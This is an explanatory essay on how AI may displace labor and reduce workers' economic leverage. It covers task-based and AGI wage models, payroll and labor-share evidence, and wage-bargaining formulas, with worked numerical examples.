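# Labor Displacement and the Loss of Human Economic Leverage: What Economists, AI Ethicists and Alignment Researchers Agree On

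## Three groups, one topic, and what it would mean to agree

Labor displacement happens when machines take over tasks that people did for pay. Spinning and weaving machines took work from artisans in the Industrial Revolution, and reapers and tractors later took it from farm laborers. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the subject because it can do much of the clerical, analytical and software work that earlier machines left to people. Economists, AI ethicists and some AI safety researchers all consider AI's effect on work a serious risk, but they have different effects in mind. Economists mostly mean unemployment and inequality. Ethicists point to the badly paid people who prepare the data AI depends on. A number of safety researchers fear that people whose work is no longer needed will lose their influence over companies and governments, even if they stay comfortable.

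These may be three views of one process, or they may have little in common beyond the word "work", in which case a remedy for one would leave the others unchanged.

### Who studies what

Labor economists study who works, at what, and for how much. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a range of tasks, each done by people or by capital (machines and software), and ask how new technology moves tasks from one to the other. They warn about machines that are only slightly better than the people they replace, since these remove work and add little productivity. They do not think automation is inherently bad for workers.

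A newer branch of economics assumes AI far more capable than any economists have observed at work. The organizers of a National Bureau of Economic Research conference at Stanford in September 2025 asked authors to assume that millions of AI systems matched or beat the world's best minds in nearly every field, and to work out what would follow. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarize the results in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. In one chapter, labor's share of income approaches zero. Another describes a "double harm" to countries that import AI, whose workers lose jobs and then lose purchasing power to monopoly suppliers. A third discusses whether AI could make central planning more efficient than markets, in which case it would be very important who controls the AI.

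AI ethicists work on harms that are already happening, and one branch of the field studies the people in the AI supply chain. In *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, Miceli, Dinika and colleagues (2025) use the term *data work* for cleaning and labeling training data, checking the output of algorithms and moderating content. They describe low wages, disturbing material and widespread wage theft, for instance when a platform rejects finished work and keeps the payment. AI created these workers' jobs rather than taking them. In the interview *Human Capital* (2026), Joan Kinyua, founding president of the Data Labelers Association of Kenya, objects to the whole "future of work" conversation on these grounds. She says that talk of reskilling is about engineers, while data labeling has existed for ten years and is still treated as an entry-level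 or temporary job.

Alignment researchers try to keep AI systems under human direction. Much of the wider debate on extreme AI risk has concerned deliberate misuse, or an AI that deceives its developers and then acts abruptly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process in which people lose influence over economies, cultures and states as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power. This is the version of the alignment concern in which work is central, and not every alignment researcher shares it.

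The boundaries between these groups are loose. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural*, call the split between "AI ethics" and "AI safety" a false binary and describe two overlapping communities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, and the safety papers more with anticipating risks from AI capabilities. Concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified the ethics papers by conference and the safety papers largely by laboratory, so their comparison shows more about how the two literatures differ than about how people do. It also leaves out labor economics.

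Economists and alignment researchers read each other's work. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists decision-making power and safety risks alongside income distribution among its nine challenges. The conference volume closes with a chapter by the economist Chad Jones on how much to spend on reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity, which he puts at probably more than 1% of GDP a year. Kulveit and colleagues take from the economists Korinek and Stiglitz the premise that AI, unlike a loom or a calculator, may compete with people at nearly all cognitive work. Some people belong to both groups. Korinek, on leave at the AI company Anthropic, and Tom Cunningham, of the AI evaluation organization METR, were among the four economists behind *We Must Act Now* (2026), a joint statement on AI and the economy.

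### A town whose factory automates

Suppose a furniture factory is the main employer in a small town. Its *value added*, meaning its sales minus what it pays other firms for wood, power and so on, is $100 million a year. It employs 1,000 people at $60,000 each, so its wage bill is $60 million. The *labor share* is the part of income that goes to people for working rather than for owning capital. Here it is 60%. Economists calculate the same ratio for whole countries.

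Now the company buys machines that saw and sand. That is displacement, whatever happens to employment afterward. Acemoglu and Restrepo use a simple identity to trace the consequences:

wage bill = value added × labor share

In their model, automation always lowers the labor share of the industry that automates. What it does to the wage bill depends on how much value added grows. If the labor share in the factory falls to 40%, the invented figures run like this:

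| | Value added | Labor share | Wage bill | What the wage bill can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | $100m | 60% | $60m | 1,000 workers at $60,000 |
| Sales grow a little | $120m | 40% | $48m | 800 workers at $60,000, or 1,000 at $48,000 |
| Sales grow by half | $150m | 40% | $60m | 1,000 workers at $60,000 |
| Sales grow by 80% | $180m | 40% | $72m | 1,200 workers at $60,000, or 1,000 at $72,000 |

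The displacement is identical in the last three rows. Workers lose in one, break even in another, and gain in the third, though their share of the factory's income falls by a third each time. The row with weak sales also shows why a lost job and a lower wage are separate events. The same $12 million loss can come as 200 layoffs or as a pay cut for everybody, and unemployment figures would show only the layoffs. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that the outcome depends on how readily people take or leave work as pay changes, and on imperfections in the labor market.

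*Economic leverage* is the ability to influence others by withholding what they need, such as work, spending or taxes. The factory's workers have it if a strike would stop production. Displacement does not always take it away. Even if all the sawyers are displaced, the assemblers can still stop the plant by striking, as long as every table needs a person to assemble it. They lose that leverage when the company can fill its orders without them.

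Being needed is also different from being able to do damage. Sawyers who have lost their jobs can still block the factory gates, but they can no longer withhold their labor. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes this distinction in a formal model of bargaining between people and AI. In the model, human leverage comes from the AI's need for people and from what the AI would lose in a conflict. These must together exceed the share that people require for the AI to accept a bargain that leaves people better off than they would otherwise be. If the AI stops needing people and only the prospect of losses from conflict sustains the relationship, it is no longer a mutualism as the model defines it.

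A third event involves the town council. Suppose its revenue used to come from taxes on wages and shop sales, and now comes from a tax on the factory's machines. It might widen the truck road and let the school decay. Every resident would still have a vote, and might still have a job at the old wage, but the council would have less reason to care how they were doing. The reverse could also happen, since 200 layoffs might produce 200 angry voters and a council more attentive than before. Whether governments behave this way is an empirical question that the factory's employment and wage records can't settle.

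Any disagreement among the residents is about a *causal model*, a statement of which things cause which that is definite enough to predict what happens when one of them changes. Suppose a shopkeeper and a union steward both say that the machines are a disaster, the shopkeeper because wages from the factory pay for the groceries, and the steward because management used to listen when the workers could stop the line. If the state mailed each household a monthly check for exactly the wages it had lost, that would repair most of the damage on the shopkeeper's model but almost none on the steward's, because management would still have no reason to listen. The AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone makes a similar point about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*. She argues that getting money to people without jobs is a different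 problem from making sure that they have power.

The story includes one more person, a worker abroad who labeled thousands of photographs of planks so that the sawing machine's camera could find knots in the wood. If the labeling platform rejects a finished batch and keeps the pay, that worker suffers a harm that comes from AI and concerns work, regardless of how many jobs the town loses.

### Four levels of agreement

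People who worry about AI and work can agree with one another at four levels:

1. Topic: the effect of AI on work is a serious matter.
2. Mechanism: harm comes about through this particular chain of causes.
3. Prediction: if that is right, these things will happen and others will not.
4. Policy: this is what someone should do.

Economists and AI researchers both take the effect of AI on jobs seriously, but many of them predict different outcomes. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), many economists argue that the effect will resemble that of earlier transitions such as the Industrial Revolution, while many AI researchers argue that AI able to do most cognitive tasks could quickly replace human labor and cause mass unemployment. The same work quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, who blames the economic system rather than the technology for the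 coming replacement of workers. Someone could accept the forecast of mass unemployment and reject Hinton's diagnosis, or the other way round.

Economists, AI ethicists and alignment researchers can all agree that labor displacement is a serious problem and still disagree about who it would hurt, how, and what would help.

People can agree that a topic matters and still disagree about policy. Bruce Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, observed that two unlikely parties supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers sold untaxed moonshine and wanted legal competitors out of the way for a day, while the Baptists held that drinking on the Sabbath was evil. Both groups thought Sunday liquor sales mattered a great deal. The bar owners presumably thought so too, but they wanted to stay open.

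Bootleggers and Baptists did agree on policy, but an observer could not have inferred their reasons from that agreement. Their reasons were incompatible, since the bootleggers needed people to keep drinking on Sunday, which the Baptists wanted to stop. The alliance would have ended if the sheriff had proposed raiding the stills.

AI researchers can work on the same topic and have little else in common. In what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "compartmentalized coexistence", for example, ethics and safety researchers attend the same conferences but state their priorities on parallel panels and talk past each other. The two authors recommend looking for shared problems to work on rather than trying to reconcile worldviews, which is harder.

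### Agreeing without a shared theory

Agreement on policy can still be valuable when the reasons for it differ, and courts depend on such agreement. Cass Sunstein (1995) named it in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, a study of legal reasoning. People settle on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on fundamental principle. When they get stuck on an abstraction, they move to particulars. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) added the reverse case, in which people accept an abstract formula such as freedom of speech but disagree about what it requires. A declaration that AI's effect on work is a grave concern would be an agreement of this abstract kind.

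The AI policy researchers Stix and Maas applied the idea to their own field, where they saw a blurry split between people concerned with near-term harms and people concerned with long-term ones. They use *incompletely theorized agreement* to mean a joint position on a concrete policy between groups that leave their deeper dispute unresolved. They think it suits cases where the dispute will not end soon and the groups share an urgent practical problem. For example, both camps might support more caution in publishing AI research that could be misused, the first because of what criminals could do with it and the second because of where open development of advanced systems could lead.

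Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement can prove brittle, since nobody has worked out where it stops applying. It can also settle at the level of a vague principle. They regard this as the worst case, because the parties get no usable policy and have also stopped arguing about what divides them.

A tax on AI shows how the brittleness could arise. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax named for tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and lists gradual disempowerment among the risks it would reduce. An economist could support the tax simply to replace the revenue that governments lose when wages shrink. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state living mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. If they are right, the tax would also make the government less dependent on its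 people, which may worsen their disempowerment. The paper recommends passing the tax early, while governments still have a reason to look after their citizens, but this leaves open what would keep governments attentive once the revenue no longer came from people's work.

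## How economists model job displacement and labor's share of income

In the furniture factory example, we assumed that the labor share fell from 60% to 40% when the factory installed its machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model explains what causes such a fall.

### Ten tasks out of a hundred

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, some tasks can be done only by people, and firms use either people or machines for the rest, whichever cost less. They define automation as machines becoming able to do tasks that only people could do before. When the machines are cheaper, firms switch to them and workers lose those tasks, which is the *displacement effect*. The switch also lowers firms' costs, so they sell more and need more people for the tasks people still do, which is the *productivity effect*. Technology also creates new tasks at which people are better than machines, as when the first websites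 had to be designed. In the model, this *reinstatement effect* always raises both the labor share and the demand for labor.

In a simple special case, production consists of 100 equally weighted tasks, and buyers always spend 1% of total income on each, buying more of a task when its price falls and less when its price rises. That 1% goes to the worker who does the task or to the owner of the machine that does it. Labor's share of income then equals the share of tasks that people do, so if people do 60 of the 100 tasks, they earn 60% of income.

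Now suppose machines take over 10 of the 60, so labor's share drops to 50%. If output was $100 before, total pay was $60, and output must grow by 20%, to $120, to keep it there. Total pay falls if output grows by less than that and rises if it grows by more. If output doubled, total pay would rise by two thirds, to $100, although labor's share would still be ten percentage points lower than before.

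If the economy then gains five new tasks that only people can do, people do 55 of 105 tasks and receive 52.4% of income. Output now has to grow by only 14.5% for total pay to hold steady.

| | Tasks done by people | Labor share | Output growth that keeps total pay at $60 | Total pay if output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 of 100 | 60% | none | $120 |
| Machines take 10 tasks | 50 of 100 | 50% | 20% | $100 |
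| 5 new human tasks appear | 55 of 105 | 52.4% | 14.5% | $105 |
| 25 new human tasks appear | 75 of 125 | 60% | none | $120 |

If machines take over ten human tasks, it takes 25 new human tasks to restore the human share, because each new task also adds to the total number of tasks. If the new human tasks replaced old machine tasks instead, ten would be enough.

Whether output grows by 20% depends on the amount of machinery as well as its quality. Suppose machines do each of the ten tasks for half of what people used to cost. If the economy has only the machinery it already owns, now spread over 50 tasks instead of 40, output in this special case rises by only 5% and total pay falls by about an eighth. If investors instead keep adding machines until a machine earns no more than it did before, the same technology doing the same tasks raises output by 38% and total pay by 15%.

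The percentage change in wages is roughly the growth of output per worker minus the percentage decline in labor's share of income. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives this rule for AI. In its baseline, AI complements workers, so wages rise even as income shifts toward capital. If AI is a perfect substitute for workers, labor's share falls faster than output per worker grows, so wages fall.

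Displacement in these models does not require unemployment. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), for example, the workforce is fixed and everyone finds work at the going wage. Displacement therefore consists entirely of tasks moving to capital, and even massive displacement is compatible with full employment.

New tasks have mattered a great deal in the past. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites research by David Autor and colleagues finding that most current employment is in occupations that did not exist in 1940. It also cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that one more industrial robot per thousand workers in the United States lowered the proportion of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In their 2019 study, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed three decades of slow employment growth to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker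 reinstatement, and slower productivity growth.

Nobody knows how many new tasks AI will create for people, and forecasts depend heavily on that number. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labor share settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear and at about 60% if new tasks fully offset automation. The strength of that offset is an input to the simulation, so the results are not evidence of which figure is more likely.

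### When machines can do nearly everything

In the task model, workers recover by moving to tasks that machines can't do. Korinek and Stiglitz worry about *worker-replacing* technological progress, in which a machine takes a person's place rather than making the person more productive. If machines substitute perfectly for workers, adding a machine affects the labor market much as adding a worker would, and no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs. Society is richer overall, so the winners could compensate the losers, but the market doesn't require them to.

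New tasks may not help much in that case. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks work into pieces so small that innovation only recombines them, so an AI that can do all the pieces can also do any new job made from them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can.) The paper's example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, which was a new occupation but consists of things people had long done: deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again.

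Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the amount of *compute*, or computing power, a machine needs to perform them. Machines then steadily become able to perform tasks higher in the ranking. The tasks are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the others. Each advance in automation lets the economy use its capital on more tasks, which raises output. It also crowds workers into the remaining tasks, which makes an additional worker less valuable. If the amount of capital is fixed, wages rise at first, while the gain in output outweighs the effect of crowding, and fall once it no longer does.

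The fall ends when labor is no longer scarcer than capital. Some people then work at tasks that machines can also do, and a worker earns exactly what an equivalent unit of capital earns. The economy gets there when

share of tasks that machines can do = capital ÷ (capital + labor)

with capital and labor in the same units. If there are equal amounts of each, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labor, it happens at 91%. In Korinek and Suh's example of the second case, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and shortly afterward they drop by about 85%. People in such an economy could watch wages rise through four fifths of the transition and conclude, quite reasonably, that automation was good for pay. So rising wages today are weak evidence against a later collapse.

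In reality, the capital stock changes as people save and invest, and Korinek and Suh simulate four futures in which it does. In "business as usual", machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year without ever taking them all, and both output and wages grow by about 2% a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth simulation, a sudden wave of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse there too, but start growing again around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make workers scarce. With the parameter values that Korinek and Suh chose, wages never fall below a little over a third of their starting level.

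The speed of automation therefore matters even if people never run out of tasks only they can do. With the same parameter values and an endless tail of hard tasks, wages grow fastest if machines take on 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18% a year, investment can't keep up and wages fall to the floor permanently. Korinek repeats in a less technical paper, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), that wages may decline if automation is too quick, whether or not it is ever complete.

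Two of Korinek and Suh's extensions to their model have opposite effects on wages. Adding a resource that nobody can make more of, such as minerals, limits investment, and wages eventually fall to the return on capital, no matter how long the tail of tasks left to humans. Automating research raises the return on every input, including labor, and can restart wage growth after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to occur but do not model them together.

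In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models where automation leads in the long run, assuming that AI can do any useful work given enough compute and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. *Supplementary* work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, is valuable, but the economy could grow indefinitely without more of it. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

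A worker's wage in this economy is at most the value of the compute an AI would need to do the same job, because that compute is what hiring a person saves. Wages stay above zero because compute has other uses. In a hypothetical economy where 100 units of compute could do the work of the entire workforce, labor's share of income is at most 50% if the economy has 100 units of compute, 10% if it has 900, and 1% if it has 9,900. Total pay need not fall as labor's share shrinks, because the rest of the economy is growing.

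That end point could be far away. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, while all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. By those estimates, the computers match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But an AI may need much less computation than a whole brain to do a particular job, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

Restrepo also proves that total wages end up no lower than they were before AGI. He argues that a representative group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so in a competitive market they must earn at least that much. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the starting points differ. Restrepo's economy begins with workers and no capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy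 where machines do nothing. They call it a collapse because workers had been earning far more with the help of machines, which they could not take with them to a zone without AI. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee can fail if the AI economy competes with people for land or energy. It also covers workers only as a group. When progress in algorithms sets the pace of automation, someone whose last remaining task becomes automatable takes a sudden pay cut.

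Restrepo's title refers to whether the economy needs workers, not to how much they are paid. He writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI economy nobody would miss them. In the terms of the furniture town example, they would have lost their economic leverage, even though they might earn more than they do now.

### Reasons to expect work for people

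Comparative advantage is the classic reply to predictions that machines will leave people with nothing to do. David Ricardo showed that a country that is worse at producing everything still gains from trade if it specializes in what it is least bad at. People could gain in the same way in an economy full of superior AI. This argument is sound for jobs, and neither Korinek and Suh's baseline model nor Restrepo's contains any unemployment, but it supports much weaker conclusions about pay. Suppose AI left some essential kind of work entirely to people. The rest of the economy would keep growing while the output of that work stayed the same, until, as Restrepo points out, it became worthwhile to use compute for that work too. The cost of the compute needed to do the same work would then limit the wage, and comparative advantage alone does not keep that cost above the price of food and rent.

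Bottlenecks are a better reason for optimism. If machines do 95 of 100 necessary steps at almost no cost, the people who can do the other five become extremely valuable. This is how wages keep rising in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario. Restrepo reaches a different result because he assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every necessary step. If even one essential step permanently required people, his conclusion would not hold, at least for those able to do that step, who might be few. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group can earn ever more while everyone else's wage falls to what capital earns.

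People may also prefer to have other people do some jobs. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs" such as priest or judge, which a society might reserve for humans even after machines can do them. Enough of these jobs would keep labor scarce and wages growing. Restrepo agrees that much human service work could survive but does not expect its pay to keep rising. His example is an AI therapist as skilled as the best in the world, available at any hour and never tired. Someone who prefers human therapists might still switch if the AI were good enough. Some amount of compute would therefore make up for the missing human touch, and the cost of that compute limits what a human therapist can charge.

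The disagreement is over whether people who prefer a human would accept a machine if it were cheap enough. If the law requires a human judge, or a congregation would never accept a robot priest, no amount of compute can replace the person, and the cap on pay disappears. Pay in such jobs could then rise with the rest of the economy, as long as people kept spending a good part of their growing income on those services. This is much easier to imagine for judges than for bookkeepers.

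### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records can show whether the AI that firms already use is displacing workers, though they can't test a theory about AGI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms. The August 2026 version follows a fixed set of firms, which together employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, through June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

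Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment among workers of all ages grew by 6% across the sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

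This shortfall came mostly from firms hiring fewer young workers, not from young workers losing jobs. Young people also became less likely to leave their employers, voluntarily or not, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. A firm that uses AI for work it would once have given to a new graduate has displaced labor in the task model's sense without dismissing anyone.

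Tallies of layoffs that companies attribute to AI do not capture this kind of displacement. They can also overcount, since a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Unemployment insurance claims are a better source because they do not depend on the employer's explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Hyman and colleagues (2026) used such claims in California and found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. The ADP sample showed no extra departures, but that finding may not hold everywhere.

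The pattern also depends on how people use AI. The AI company Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds was about 10% lower for each standard deviation higher an occupation scored on handing tasks over. For workers in their forties, employment was about 2% higher for each additional standard deviation of collaborative use. These results resemble the displacement effect for beginners and the productivity effect for older workers. Base salaries hardly changed in either group, but the data exclude bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI.

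Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and other economists have proposed different explanations. Frank and colleagues found that conditions in exposed jobs had begun to worsen before ChatGPT. The ADP data partly support this. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth up to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 of those 30 points reversed the pandemic boom, leaving 17 to explain. Rodgers and Kassens point to the business cycle, because young people suffer most when firms neither hire nor fire. Lambert and Schindler find that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI in their data on online profiles and job postings. In the ADP data, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 to 15 percentage points, and adjusting for sensitivity to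 interest rates does not change it.

Education is a more serious difficulty, because adjusting for the proportion of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. In the panel of firms that starts in 2021 instead of 2018, the same adjustment shrinks the gap from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the written, formal knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

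The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is within the margin of error. But within professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. The decline in entry-level hiring therefore looks well supported in white-collar industries but uncertain for the economy as a whole. ADP's firms are also larger than average, so smaller firms may have hired some of the graduates they didn't.

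### Less than half of national income

A fall in labor's share of income would be a more general sign of displacement. In the third quarter of 2026, US pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, according to Commerce Department data in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year is on course to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits meanwhile reached a record share.

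The 49.6% and the more familiar labor share of about 60% are different statistics, so the gap between them doesn't mean that workers have just lost ten points. The 49.6% is what employers pay their employees, divided by all the income in the country, including the earnings of the self-employed, sales taxes, the money firms set aside as their equipment wears out, and the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. The 60% figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, covers businesses and counts part of what self-employed people earn as pay for their work.

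Labor's measured share of income can vary widely with the definition, even when nobody's pay changes. In an invented economy with an income of $100, employees receive $50 and the self-employed earn $10, of which $6 is a fair wage for their labor. Worn-out equipment accounts for $16, and sales taxes, profits, rent and interest for the other $24. Employee pay alone is 50% of income. Adding the $6 for the labor of the self-employed raises labor's share to 56%. Excluding the $16 for worn-out equipment, which nobody can spend, raises it to 67% ($56 out of $84).

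The figure comparable with the old 60% is 52.8%, which comes from the same series and appears in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve cited the same figure in a November speech. He said the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War until it began to fall in 2001. The decline is large on this measure too, but it started two decades before generative AI.

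Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts the fall in labor's share of nonfarm business income from a peak of 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. The share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least nine of the 12.5 points were lost before ChatGPT's release. AI might account for some of the recent drop below 54%, but the share would have been close to a record low without it.

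*US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) lists automation, globalization and weaker unions as possible causes of the older decline. Automation here includes decades of industrial robots and ordinary software. Globalization can lower labor's share if firms move abroad the work on which they spent the most in wages. The AI boom could lower the share too, even if AI replaces nobody, for instance if enormous profits go to chipmakers with relatively few employees.

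Unlike the other causes, weaker unions lower labor's share without changing who or what does the work. If the furniture company had kept all its sawyers but paid them less for the same tables, labor's share of its income would have fallen, just as it did when the machines arrived.

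## Bargaining power at work, with and without job losses

Whether the furniture company can pay its sawyers less for the same tables depends on their *bargaining power*, the economic leverage that they or their union have over the company. Workers can lose bargaining power without losing their jobs. They may lose it simply because a machine could do their work cheaply, even if the company never buys one.

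### A pay cut with nobody dismissed

Economists often use a simple formula for the wage that comes out of a negotiation:

w = b + β(p − b)

Here w is the wage and p is what the work is worth to the employer. The worker's *outside option*, b, is what the worker gets if the talks fail, such as pay from another job or unemployment benefits. The two sides divide p − b, and the worker's share of it, β, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures bargaining strength.

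Suppose a bookkeeper's work is worth $50 an hour to the employer, the bookkeeper could earn $20 elsewhere, and β is 0.5. The wage is 20 + 0.5 × (50 − 20) = $35.

Now a vendor offers an AI that does the same work for $30 an hour. The employer will no longer pay a person more than $30, so 30 replaces 50 in the formula, and the wage becomes 20 + 0.5 × (30 − 20) = $25. The bookkeeper costs less than the AI and keeps the job, but earns $10 an hour less than before, even though the employer hasn't bought the AI. The wage fell because the employer has a better outside option, not because the bookkeeper negotiates less well (β is still 0.5).

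If the AI costs less than $20, no wage suits both sides. At $15, for example, the employer won't pay more than $15 and the bookkeeper won't work for less than $20, so the AI gets the job. But if other employers can use the same AI, the bookkeeper's alternatives get worse too:

| Situation | Most the employer will pay | Worker's outside option | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $50 | $20 | $35 |
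| AI costs $30 | $30 | $20 | $25 |
| AI costs $22 | $22 | $20 | $21 |
| AI costs $15 | $15 | $20 | no deal, and the worker leaves for $20 |
| AI costs $15 and other jobs pay less | $15 | $10 | $12.50 |

The bookkeeper who loses the job ends up with $20 an hour, while the one in the last row who keeps it earns $12.50. Someone who looked only at layoffs would wrongly conclude that the first bookkeeper is worse off.

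The formula may somewhat overstate the threat. It assumes that the AI is as good as the person and that switching costs nothing. In some other bargaining models, an alternative affects the wage only if the employer would prefer it to the current deal. A $30 AI would then bring the wage down from $35 to $30 and no further, and a $40 AI would have no effect.

Even when employers compete for workers, the cost of a perfect substitute limits pay, as Korinek and Stiglitz argue. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes how lower wages could protect some jobs by making automation less attractive. But if wages fell almost to the cost of AI, people who kept their jobs would still lose their purchasing power, through low pay instead of layoffs.

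Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School gave Quartz (2026) the example of a junior lawyer who could once demand 20% of the hours billed to clients. With AI, the lawyer bills more but takes 10%, because "if you demand anything more, there's AI". At that rate, the lawyer would have to bill twice as much to earn the same as before.

### Employer power and unions

An employer may be able to hold pay down even without a machine. Economists use *monopsony*, literally a market with a single buyer, to describe the position of any employer that can lower pay without losing all its workers. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, follow the economist Alan Manning in tracing much of this power to the difficulty of changing jobs. People have to find and apply for another job, rearrange child care and commuting, perhaps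 switch health insurance, and leave colleagues they like. In the formula, all of this lowers b. If another job pays $23 an hour but moving to it costs the equivalent of $3 an hour, the outside option is only $20.

Economists measure monopsony power by how many workers leave when pay is lower. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, estimate that in US knowledge industries 1% lower pay is associated with about 2.3% more departures. In a perfectly competitive market, nearly everyone would leave. They apply a textbook rule, only as an illustration, which implies that workers receive about 82 cents of each extra dollar they bring in. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, uses a different method and estimates that workers at the average German manufacturer receive 79 cents of each extra euro they bring in.

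Unions raise wages by worsening the employer's outside option. Suppose a company has 100 bookkeepers and could replace any one of them with a stranger for $22 an hour. A bookkeeper bargaining alone gets $21. If all 100 bargain together and walk out, the company can't replace them overnight, and it loses work worth $50 an hour for each missing bookkeeper. The most it will pay is $50 again, and the wage is $35. *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023) models collective bargaining this way. In the model, a firm that reaches no agreement loses its whole workforce and must rehire everyone in the next period.

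Collective bargaining protects workers who are individually replaceable because recruits are scarce and slow to train. AI may be neither, and bargaining protects workers much less if a machine can replace all of them at once. If the company can start 100 copies of the AI on the first day of a strike for $30 an hour each, the most it will pay the union's members is $30, and their wage falls to $25.

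### Is unequal power the real problem?

In a report for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors stronger unions, Bivens and Zipperer argue that most US workers have had weak wage growth since 1979 because policymakers let unions decline, let the minimum wage erode and tolerated high unemployment. They reject technology as the cause and argue that the balance of power determines whom it helps.

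Bivens and Zipperer illustrate this with the electronic monitors in long-haul trucks. Trucking companies first installed them to check that drivers took their required rest. The monitors now appeal to employers as a way to pay drivers only for time spent moving cargo. But they could also show that a driver had spent hours waiting at a port, as many did without pay during the supply-chain problems of 2021 and 2022. Bivens and Zipperer think the Teamsters, the truckers' union, would have been strong enough in the 1950s to reject the monitors.

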